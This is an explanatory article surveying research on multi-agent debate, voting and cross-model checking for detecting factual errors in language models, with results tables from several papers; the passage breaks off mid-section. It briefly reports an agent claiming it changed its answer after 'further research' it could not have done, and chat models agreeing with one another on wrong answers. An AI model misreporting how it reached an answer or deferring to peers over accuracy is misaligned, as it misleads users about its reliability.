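# Multi-agent debate and cross-model checking for factual accuracy

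## How comparing answers can expose a factual error

Multi-agent debate and cross-model checking are two ways to catch factual mistakes in the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own to produce a final group answer. In cross-model checking, a second model only examines what the first one wrote. Both methods require only sending questions and reading replies, so they work on commercial models whose internals are secret.

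Both also rest on the observation that a model's answer tends to change from one attempt to the next when it does not know a fact, and to stay the same when it does. The one large exception is a misconception the model picked up in training, which it also repeats.

### Hallucination

Researchers call these factual mistakes hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe them as plausible falsehoods delivered with too much confidence. For their first example, in May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

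No rule predicts a person's birthday, so a model can get it right reliably only if the date was in its training text, preferably many times. Einstein's birthday appears often, and models seldom get it wrong. An ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that the share of facts that appear only once sets a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests on which developers compete discourage this, because a lucky guess scores a point and "I don't know" usually scores nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, nine give no credit for it.

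In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, but they found that only 35% of the recent hallucination papers they audited define it that way. The narrow definition is the useful one for fact-checking, because a date stated without a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" gives the reader no reason to look it up.

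### Why one model gives several answers

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks other tokens more often.

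*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates how a model's probabilities differ between facts it knows and facts it doesn't. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives a high probability to "footballer" and a very low one to "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the probabilities are nearly flat, so the model's answer is probably wrong and will probably change on the next attempt. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern more generally. Probability concentrates on one answer when the model "knows" it, which is shorthand for that concentration, and otherwise spreads over all the answers that sound plausible.

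Manakul and colleagues tested a way to detect factual errors by comparing a model's answers with each other, without consulting an outside source. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about individuals, generated 20 more about each person, and scored every sentence of the original by how well the extra passages supported it. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. The consistency scores identified these inaccurate sentences better than methods based on the model's token probabilities.

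Comparing samples word for word would raise false alarms, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning, treating two as the same if each implied the other, then measured how widely the samples spread over the groups. Llama 2, a 2023 model, answered Portugal every time they asked which country has fado as its national music, but gave a different function each time they asked what the protein stard10 does. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, the measure scored 0.790 at telling wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

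Later work is less encouraging. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 hallucination methods on two models and found that the detection methods flagged openly hesitant answers more often than confident errors, which readers most need help spotting.

### Errors that repeat

Training text contains falsehoods, some of them widely repeated, and a model can learn one as firmly as a fact. The model then puts most of its probability on the wrong answer, and every sample gives that answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with such errors.

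In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave two versions of Llama 3 a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, shuffling the options. One version changed its answer with the order, while the other repeatedly chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would count both as the same mistake. Across 16 open models released between 2021 and 2024, most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, repeated across prompts, while on the medical benchmark Med-HALT far more of them changed with the prompt. The detection methods they tried separated stable answers from unstable ones much more clearly than right answers from wrong ones.

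The papers use "confabulation" in conflicting ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it for an error that changes from sample to sample, while Kim and colleagues use it for one that persists however the question is reworded. To tell the kinds apart, Kim and colleagues ask the question in about ten different phrasings, since some errors that look stable under one wording change under another.

The problem persists in better models. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), errors that vary between samples become much rarer as models grow, while errors that repeat stay as frequent or become more so. Agreement can therefore be badly misleading on hard questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed from the start on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On the much harder MedXpertQA, the eight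 agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

The same study tried to overturn these verdicts. An instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746. Retrieved documents arguing against the answer overturned between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the benchmark, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Most wrong verdicts still stood, but the gap suggests that information from outside the model's own samples can help. A different model is another outside source, and *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that the errors a model repeats often differ from those another model repeats, though by no means always.

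### What a vote can do

In these procedures, an agent is one running instance of a language model, and several agents may be copies of the same model. Agents give their initial answers before any of them has seen another's. The simplest way to use these answers is to take a majority vote, which selects the most common one without discussion.

Self-consistency compares multiple answers from a single model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many solutions, and counted the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. They expected different correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer and faulty ones to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The method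 needs answers that software can count, such as numbers or option letters. For free text, someone first has to decide when two answers match.

The arithmetic of voting shows when to expect such a gain. Take three agents, each right 70% of the time, and a question with only two possible answers. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Two particular agents are right and the third wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and since any of the three may be the odd one out, this counts three times and gives 0.441. The majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the same sum is 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, and the vote does worse than any one agent alone. More voters push the result further in whichever direction it was already going:

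| Accuracy of each agent | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

These figures assume that the agents err independently. If all three learned the same misconceptions and are always wrong on the same questions, the majority stays at 70%, no better than a single agent.

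Repeated samples from one model are independent on any single question, since nothing passes between them. But "70% accurate" is an average over questions, and a majority vote can lower it. Suppose a model is always right on half the questions and has a 40% chance of being right on each of the others. A majority vote over three samples changes nothing on the first half but reduces accuracy on the second to 35.2%, so overall accuracy falls from 70% to 67.6%. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) makes the same distinction between two sources of false agreement, a model's consistent tendency to give one wrong answer to a particular question and any dependence between samples beyond that.

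Voting also assumes that the right answer is the most likely one. With two options, its probability must be above 50%, but with more options it can be much lower. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the right answer can still win the vote when a model gives it only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are spread out. For example, if there are seven wrong answers at 10% each, three voters reach 34.2% accuracy with ties broken at random, and a large enough number of voters will almost always pick the right answer. If the whole 70% falls on one wrong answer instead, a large vote will almost always be wrong. The textbook also says that accuracy always rises with more samples, which the 40% row of the table contradicts.

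Whether models' wrong answers differ from one another depends on the type of question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that they do on competition mathematics, where many wrong answers are possible. Wrong answers matched more often on graduate-level science questions, which the paper attributes to shared misconceptions, and most often on multiple-choice questions with ten options, where few wrong answers are possible.

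### Discussion and checking

Discussion is an attempt to use the reasons behind each answer, which a vote discards. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, compare it to writing a biography from several sources and looking harder wherever they conflict. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe a procedure in which each agent gives an initial answer, then rewrites it over one or more rounds after reading the others' latest answers, and a vote on the last round decides. Because this procedure also ends in a vote, the fair comparison is with a vote on the initial answers. Otherwise, any gain from voting would be credited to the discussion.

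Cross-model checking leaves the first model's answer unchanged. A second model, the verifier model, answers the same question or judges the claim, and the user compares the two responses. Xue and colleagues interpret agreement as raising confidence in the answer, and disagreement as a sign that at least one model is probably hallucinating. Disagreement is a warning that doesn't identify which model is wrong, so someone still has to decide whether to withhold the answer, look it up or ask again.

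"Debate" also has an older meaning in AI safety. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum contest in which two agents argue in turns before a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. It was meant to help people supervise AI systems too capable for them to check directly, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In the original game the agents choose their own answers, which may be the same, but many later experiments assign them opposite sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used assigned sides in debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while results with weaker models as judges were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak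 Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let a critic agree or disagree freely with a proposed answer, and found that this helped the judging model in three of five pairings. The paper distinguishes this from multi-agent debate for factual accuracy, where there is no judge to persuade and the agents are free to agree with one another.

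## Running a debate between copies of a model

Du and colleagues introduced the best-known method of multi-agent debate in a May 2023 preprint and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Their agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, so their initial answers differ only because sampling is random.

### The procedure

With three agents, the debate runs like this:

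1. Each agent receives the question in its own conversation and writes an initial answer with its reasoning.
2. The software pastes the other two agents' answers, reasoning included, into each agent's conversation and asks for an updated answer.
3. The software repeats step 2 with the latest answers, for a number of rounds fixed in advance.
4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common of their last answers wins.

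One version of the request in step 2 reads "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response". Agents hold on to their own answers for longer when the request is instead to treat the other answers "as additional advice".

Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two agents solving a problem about a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The second agent worked out at once that there were 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. The first agent called the number of rubies x but wrote the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35), subtracting 35 from the rubies instead of the diamonds. It then tried several values of x, settled on 40, and answered 225.

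After reading the second agent's solution, the first agent accepted that there were 140 rubies, but it still subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 245 emeralds and a total of 560. It answered 595 only after reading the solution again. If the debate had stopped after one exchange, the two agents would have split between 560 and 595, with no majority.

### Counting rounds and calls

Three agents that each answer once and update once make six calls to the model. Du and colleagues call this two rounds because they count the initial answers as round one, as does *Reasoning Consensus* (2026). In a paper that starts counting at the first exchange, "three agents, two rounds" would mean nine calls. The number of calls is therefore a better basis for comparing papers than the number of rounds. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) used calls in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*,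 giving each of five debate methods about six per question.

The number of calls also doesn't measure how much the agents have to read. In every exchange each agent reads everyone else's answer, so three agents read six answers between them and ten agents read 90. Du and colleagues report only the tokens that agents write. On multiple-choice exam questions, these came to about 92 for a single agent, 422 for a six-answer vote and 528 for a debate.

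### The original results

Du and colleagues ran their main tests on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, with three agents and two rounds. They compared debate with a single agent, with a single agent told to check its own answer once, and with a majority vote over six initial answers, which takes as many calls as the debate. The arithmetic problems were sums such as 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12, and MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The published scores, in percent, were:

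| Test | One agent | One agent, self-checked | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Biographies | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | none | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
| MMLU | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |

Debate came first on every test, but its lead over the vote is much smaller than its lead over a single agent. On GSM8K and MMLU it beat the vote by about four points, or about four questions, since each test had only 100. The ± figures there are roughly one standard error, the amount a score typically moves when a different 100 questions are drawn, and the lead is only about that large. The lead is more believable because it recurred in other tests. Debate beat the vote by five and eight points on two further sets of GSM8K questions,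 and with GPT-4 on MMLU it scored 88.0 against 84.0.

The arithmetic comparison changed between versions of the paper. Du and colleagues reported 69.0 ± 4.6 for majority voting in the preprint and 75.0 ± 3.9 in the published version, which cuts debate's lead from 12.8 points to 6.8. The preprint's table of factual tests had no majority vote. The published table adds one for MMLU but not for the biographies, on the grounds that a majority can't be taken over free text. Debate's gain of 7.8 points on biographies, the paper's most natural test of factual accuracy, therefore can't be compared with a vote. A filter that kept only the sentences that most drafts support, similar to the consistency scores of Manakul and colleagues, would have been a fair baseline.

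Du and colleagues ran two smaller experiments that help explain where the gain came from. In the first, effectively a reflection control, several agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, and a vote decided the final answer. This scored 76.0 on arithmetic, 80.0 on GSM8K and 65.0 on MMLU, within two points of the plain vote each time, so revision alone added little. In the second, agents saw one another's final answers without the reasoning, and MMLU accuracy fell from 71.1 to 63.0, about the level of a single agent and below the plain vote. These results suggest that the gain came from seeing the other agents' reasoning.

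The method's inventors got these results on models that are now old. Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods, including this one, and found that none reliably beat self-consistency, a simpler method.

### Scoring the biographies

For the biography test, Du and colleagues collected facts about 524 well-known computer scientists from Wikipedia and asked the agents for a bullet-point biography of each. ChatGPT then compared each biography with the facts, one at a time, and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" as to whether the two were consistent. The score excludes the "uncertain" answers. Human checkers reviewed 100 of these judgements and agreed with 93. In six of the other seven, ChatGPT was too strict, marking a fact as contradicted when the biography had only left part of it out.

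This way of scoring favours caution. If a biography never mentions where someone studied, the correct verdict on that fact is "uncertain", and the omission does not lower the score. During debate, agents whose drafts disagree about a date or a prize often leave it out, so the final biography can score higher because it contains less. Many readers would accept less detail in exchange for fewer errors, but 73.8% is not the share of facts about a person's life that the agents got right.

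When a question asks directly for a fact, the agents can't leave it out. Asked where the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born, one agent answered Spain and the other Cuba. After one exchange both answered Cuba, and the first agent attributed its new answer to "further research", which it had no means of doing. Du and colleagues note that in such cases the agents always converge on one answer, but not necessarily the correct one.

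Errors can also remain in the biographies after the debate. In one published example, an agent still credited David S. Johnson with the 2013 Turing Award, which went to Leslie Lamport.

Du and colleagues found it very hard to talk an agent out of an answer that every copy had given from the start. They suggest that how easily an agent is persuaded could measure its confidence, since agents asked directly reported high confidence in nearly every answer. However, agents could also appear highly confident in a misconception by this measure.

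### When every agent starts out wrong

Unlike a majority vote, debate can produce an answer that no agent gave at first. Du and colleagues report many cases in which all the agents first answered incorrectly but reached the correct answer by the end of the debate.

In one example, two agents had to calculate 23 + 19 × 22 + 22 − 7 × 9, which equals 400. The first correctly reduced this to 23 + 418 + 22 − 63 but added it up to 460. The second subtracted 63 from 22, then added 22 again, and got 422. After reading the second solution, the first agent pointed out the misplaced subtraction and corrected its own mistake when it redid the sum. Both agents then reached 400. In another example, three agents began with 236, −214 and 210, and all ended with the correct answer of 160.

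The same thing happened once between different models, when ChatGPT debated Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The question was how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB a minute if the computer restarts 40% of the way through, which takes 20 minutes, and the download has to start over. ChatGPT correctly counted 40 minutes before the restart and 20 for the restart itself, but allowed only 60 minutes for the second attempt. Bard's total was also wrong, but its solution correctly gave 100 minutes for downloading the whole file. ChatGPT combined that figure with its own first two and reached the correct answer of 160 minutes.

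All of these are calculations, so an agent can check each step once another solution has drawn attention to it. Recalling a birthday involves no such steps, and if no copy of the model produces the right date, the agents have little to work it out from. These rescues are therefore weak evidence that debate can supply a missing fact.

### More agents, more rounds and firmer prompts

The simplest way to strengthen a debate is to add agents or rounds. Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic rose steadily with more agents, and with more rounds up to the four they tried. Ten agents debating for two rounds reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for a majority vote over 50 initial answers.

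On MMLU, by contrast, ten agents scored 71.0% and three scored 71.1%, while the vote stayed at 67.0% whether it counted six answers or 50. One would expect this if the remaining mistakes were mostly ones that the model repeats.

Extra rounds don't always help either. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied the number of agents and the number of rounds separately on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Going from one agent to ten raised accuracy slightly. Going from one round to ten before the vote lowered it slightly, apart from a jump at the tenth round. When they also let agents challenge and replace the final answer, the replacements were no better overall. They recommend spending extra model calls on more agents rather than more rounds.

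How quickly agents give way depends on the wording of the update request. Agents that update readily can be misled by a wrong agent as well as corrected by a right one. After three rounds on GSM8K, agents given the short prompt agreed on 96.1% of questions, while those given the "additional advice" prompt agreed on 92.3% and were more accurate. Du and colleagues suspected that training a raw language model to be a polite assistant makes it more agreeable, and they tested this on Llama, an open model from Meta. After a debate on MMLU, copies of the raw version agreed on 74.3% of questions and copies of the chat version agreed on all of them. Debate between copies of the chat version scored only 47.7% on MMLU, so they agreed on wrong answers about as often as right ones.

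Another simple change is to give the agents different personas. When Du and colleagues told them to answer as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, MMLU accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.2%, but the difference was smaller than the error bar on either score.

### Opposed sides and a judge

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* presents a debate designed to fix what Liang, He and colleagues (2023) call degeneration of thought, in which a model that has settled on an answer keeps defending it when asked to reflect, even if the answer is wrong.

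One example is a puzzle about how many times a small circle turns as it rolls around the outside of a circle three times as wide. The answer is four. The small circle turns three times because its circumference fits three times into the larger one, and the trip around the large circle adds one more turn, which is easy to miss. A single model answered three, reviewed its work, and said it was confident in that answer.

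Their remedy is to have an affirmative agent answer first and to instruct a negative agent to disagree, giving its own reasons and answer. After each round, a third agent, the judge, decides whether the exchange contains a correct solution, and ends the debate if it does. If three rounds pass without one, the judge picks an answer from the whole transcript. Liang and colleagues ran the debates at temperature 0, where repeated samples barely differ, so the variety had to come from the instructions.

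They tested the debate on 200 arithmetic puzzles chosen because the intuitive answer is usually wrong. GPT-3.5 solved 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with the debate. GPT-4 solved 51.0% alone, so switching to the stronger model improved accuracy more than adding debate to GPT-3.5 did.

The design did badly on ordinary questions. When Du and colleagues compared it with their own method, it scored 51.5% on arithmetic, 61.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MMLU, each well below a single agent. They attributed the difference between the methods to theirs keeping the agents focused on reasoning. A simpler explanation, which fits both papers, is that telling an agent to disagree helps when the first answer is usually wrong but hurts when it is usually right. Neither group is neutral about its own method, but the gaps are large.

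Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the agents were pushed to disagree when translating ambiguous Chinese sentences. Some pressure to disagree improved the translations, but ordering the agents to disagree on every point did not give the best results. Going from two debaters to four lowered the average human rating from 3.69 to 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they read some of the transcripts, they found that agents in larger groups lost track of what others had argued.

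In debates between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a GPT-4 judge picked GPT-4's answer 136 times out of 200 when GPT-4 spoke second and 120 times when it spoke first. Liang and colleagues interpret this as favouritism towards the judge's own model, and they recommend using the same model for both debaters and the judge, or a judge whose model differs from both debaters'. But GPT-4 was also the stronger translator, so some of those verdicts may have been right.

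### Stopping early

The judge also decides when to stop each debate. Most of the translation debates ended after one round. When Liang and colleagues forced every debate to continue, the automatic quality score peaked after the first round and then fell, and even that peak was below the score reached when the judge controlled stopping. Harder sentences needed more rounds, so a fixed number will be too many for some questions and too few for others.

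Zhang and colleagues compared five methods, and only Du and colleagues' method runs for a fixed number of rounds. A debate without a judge can stop as soon as all the agents agree. This rule saves model calls, but it also ends the debate when the agents all agree on a wrong answer.

### Weighting votes by confidence

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2024) uses agents that run on different models. Each agent gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the others see all three before they revise. Each final vote then counts in proportion to a rescaled version of its confidence, so a guess counts for less than a firm answer, unlike in an ordinary vote.

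The rescaling compensates for language models reporting high confidence almost regardless of whether they are right. Suppose two agents choose A with confidence 0.8 each and a third chooses B with confidence 1.0. Without rescaling, A wins by 1.6 to 1.0. When three agents' scores all lie between 0.8 and 1, any two outweigh the third, so the weighted vote is equivalent to a majority vote. If the rescaling turned 0.8 into 0.3 and left 1.0 unchanged, B would win by 1.0 to 0.6.

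On StrategyQA, *ReConcile* did better with this weighted vote than with a simple majority vote or the most confident agent's answer. The risk is that an agent that is both certain and wrong gets more than an equal share of the vote. It is also unclear how much of the method's success comes from the weighting, since Chen and colleagues describe the diversity between models as critical to its performance.

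### Limiting who reads whom

Other researchers changed which answers each agent reads. In the original procedure, every agent reads every other agent's answer, which takes a lot of computation and spreads each mistake to the whole group in a single exchange. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) let each agent read only some of the others' answers. For example, six agents read 30 answers per round in a full exchange, but 12 if they form a ring and read only their two neighbours' answers. Li and colleagues found that sparse debates matched or beat the full exchange with much less computation.

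Having each copy read fewer of the others' answers can improve accuracy because wrong answers spread more slowly. Correct answers also spread more slowly, which suggests that an intermediate amount of reading is best. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) traced correct and incorrect outputs through networks of different density and found that moderately sparse ones usually performed best.

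Several later systems choose the connections between agents more carefully. In *CortexDebate* (2025), for example, each agent debates only with those that the system rates as helpful to it. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) questions whether this is worth the effort, and reports that a far simpler rule is cost-effective: give each agent randomly chosen peers, never the same one twice. Any proposed network that is more elaborate should at least have to outperform this rule.

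A centralised alternative is to condense the other agents' answers into one summary before passing them on. Du and colleagues did this mainly to save space when the group was large, but accuracy also rose slightly, from 85.0% to 87.0% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 73.0% on MMLU. However, an error in the summary would reach every agent that reads it.

### Voting or consensus at the end

A debate also needs a rule for turning the agents' final answers into one. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven such rules, using three agents all running Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. Under the three consensus rules, agents state whether they agree with the previous message, and the debate ends once more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agree, depending on the rule. Under the four voting rules, agents discuss for three rounds and then vote on the proposed solutions.

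The four voting rules let agents pick one solution, rank them all, divide 25 points among them, or approve as many as they like. The last of these barely worked. Agents tended to approve everything, and 59% of the debates ended without a decision. The table leaves it out and shows average scores for the rest, beside those of one agent reasoning step by step:

| Test | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
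|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge questions, where it was 2.8 points better on average, and that voting suits reasoning questions, where it was 13.2 points better. They suggest that consensus makes several agents check the same statement, which catches small factual errors, while voting preserves different lines of reasoning.

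The pattern is less consistent than the averages suggest. On MMLU and GPQA, the difference between consensus and voting is no larger than the usual variation between repeated runs, so the main evidence for consensus on factual questions comes from MMLU-Pro. The advantage of voting comes almost entirely from SQuAD and MuSR, since the difference on StrategyQA is 0.2 points. Even on SQuAD, consensus did better on the questions that the text doesn't answer.

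Agents also debated for longer under voting rules, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 under consensus rules, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the extra discussion. On factual questions, consensus did at least as well as voting, and its shorter debates required less computation.

The order in which agents speak may matter as much as the rule for choosing the final answer. In these debates the agents took turns, and the later ones often only refined the first agent's answer. Making every agent write its own draft before any discussion raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points on average. Kaesberg and colleagues then removed the conversation, so that agents saw only the solutions from the previous round and revised their own. With the voting rules, this gained 7.4 points over the turn-taking debate. It is nearly the same procedure that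 Du and colleagues started with.

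## Using one model to check another's claims

The simplest way to check a model's answer is to ask the model whether it is sure. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) tried this on ChatGPT in *LM vs LM*. The model answered "no" for only 18% to 36% of its wrong claims, depending on the set of questions. More elaborate checks ask the same model or a different one further questions.

### Cross-examination

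Cohen and colleagues modelled their method on courtroom cross-examination. One model, the examiner, questions the model that made the claim, and a contradiction counts against the claim. In their example, the model claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The examiner asked who the god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, and whether Hera or any other god has a connection with marriage. The model then named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage. After one more question about Hymenaeus, the examiner concluded that the original claim was wrong.

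An examination has three stages:

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it. The software puts them to the model under test one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the answers and either asks follow-up questions or states that it has none. This stage repeats for at most five turns.
3. The examiner gives its verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". Any other reply counts as a rejection, which happened in 9% to 15% of examinations.

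This method uses no outside information. In two of the three set-ups, the examiner was the same model as the one under test, but with different instructions. In the third, ChatGPT examined Llama 7B, a small open model.

Cohen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four sets: LAMA and PopQA, which turn database facts into questions, TriviaQA, and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. Precision is the share of rejected claims that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the examiner rejected. The table gives both, in percent, for a vote over three examinations of each claim, with ChatGPT as the examiner:

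| Question set | ChatGPT's claims that were wrong | Precision | Recall | Llama's claims that were wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1 | 86.6 | 75.8 | 46.1 | 82.9 | 73.9 |
| TriviaQA | 22.8 | 84.5 | 80.8 | 51.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Natural Questions | 46.7 | 82.3 | 76.1 | 66.2 | 83.7 | 74.2 |
| PopQA | 54.4 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 75.1 | 88.3 | 77.4 |

On LAMA, about 191 of ChatGPT's 1,000 claims were wrong. The examiner caught about 145 of them but rejected about 22 correct claims. About 46 of the 833 accepted claims were wrong, an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 19.1% before checking. The precision on PopQA is less impressive than it looks because three-quarters of Llama's claims there were wrong. Rejecting every claim would have caught every error with 75.1% precision.

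Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with a large part of the result, but much of that gain probably came from voting. With GPT-3 in both roles on Natural Questions, removing the follow-up questions lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 78.0 to 68.3. The 78.0 comes from a vote over three examinations, while the 68.3 presumably comes from one, since the three seem to differ only in their follow-up questions. A single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5. Comparing single examinations with and without follow-up questions, the questions added between 0.2 and 3.9 points across the four sets, less than the vote added.

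The examiner did better on falsehoods that Cohen and colleagues had asked the models to make up. With ChatGPT as the examiner, the vote rejected 87% to 99% of them. These falsehoods were easier to catch. One placed Fontenay in Antarctica, for example, and a model that makes up a falsehood on request may well give the right answer when questioned.

Real errors are harder to expose because the model can get the examiner's questions wrong too. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had answered its questions incorrectly. In one case, the model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When asked directly, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. An octahedron has six corners, but the model's answers were consistent with each other because they correctly described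 a cube.

The method also takes a lot of computation because it uses six or seven questions per claim on average. Cohen and colleagues expected it to work less well with models below about ten billion parameters, which followed instructions poorly at the time.

### Rewording the question and asking a second model

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, rephrasing the question or asking a second model can expose the error. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does both, and later work on comparing answers across models builds on it. In the paper's example, the model under test repeatedly and wrongly denied that 3691 is a prime number, usually giving 7 and 13 as its divisors. When asked "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?", the same model answered yes. A second model answered the original question correctly.

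One method generates ten rewordings of a question and collects answers to them from the model under test, a verifier model, or both. A language model then judges whether each new question-and-answer pair means the same as the original pair. It needs the questions as well as the answers because "no" to "Does 3691 have any factors besides 1 and itself?" agrees with "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?". The original answer is considered more suspect when more pairs conflict with it.

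Papers on error detection usually report AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured it for GPT-3.5 on 250 answers from each of two question sets. The verifier model in this table is Guanaco 33B, an open model from 2023:

| Check | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
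|---|---|---|
| Same model, same question | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Same model, reworded questions | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Verifier model | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Both models | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Checking GPT-3.5's answers with a second model helped on HotpotQA, where Zhang, Li and colleagues report that the second model outperformed GPT-3.5. On Natural Questions, this check was less useful than rewording the question for GPT-3.5, and combining the two methods was no better than rewording alone.

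The highest scores come from a weaker test, in which the methods judged the false answer "No, it is not a prime number" for each of 500 prime numbers. Guanaco's answers exposed 94.4% of these errors, but a verifier model that answered "yes" to every question would have exposed them all.

Another test asked whether a given state had ever had a senator from a given college, where the correct answer was always no. Rewording alone caught 97.0% of the false answers, but the verifier model caught only 45.6%, and a smaller one 21.0%, because both often declined to answer. Combining the checks with Guanaco caught 85.6%, fewer than rewording alone. Anyone who runs such a check should therefore record refusals separately from agreement and disagreement.

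### Measuring agreement within and between models

Xue and colleagues asked how much a second model can add to the best possible use of the first model's own consistency. They sampled ten answers to a question and compared every answer with every other. A small language model scored each comparison from 0 to 1 for how strongly the first answer entails the second, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too.

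The scores form a table with ten rows and ten columns, which Xue and colleagues call the self-entailment matrix. They subtract the average of its 100 scores from 1 to get the mean pairwise distance:

self-distance = 1 − average score between the model's own answers

It is 0 if all ten answers entail one another. If no two different answers match, only the ten comparisons of an answer with itself score 1, so the distance is 0.9. For the cross-distance, the columns hold ten answers from the verifier model instead:

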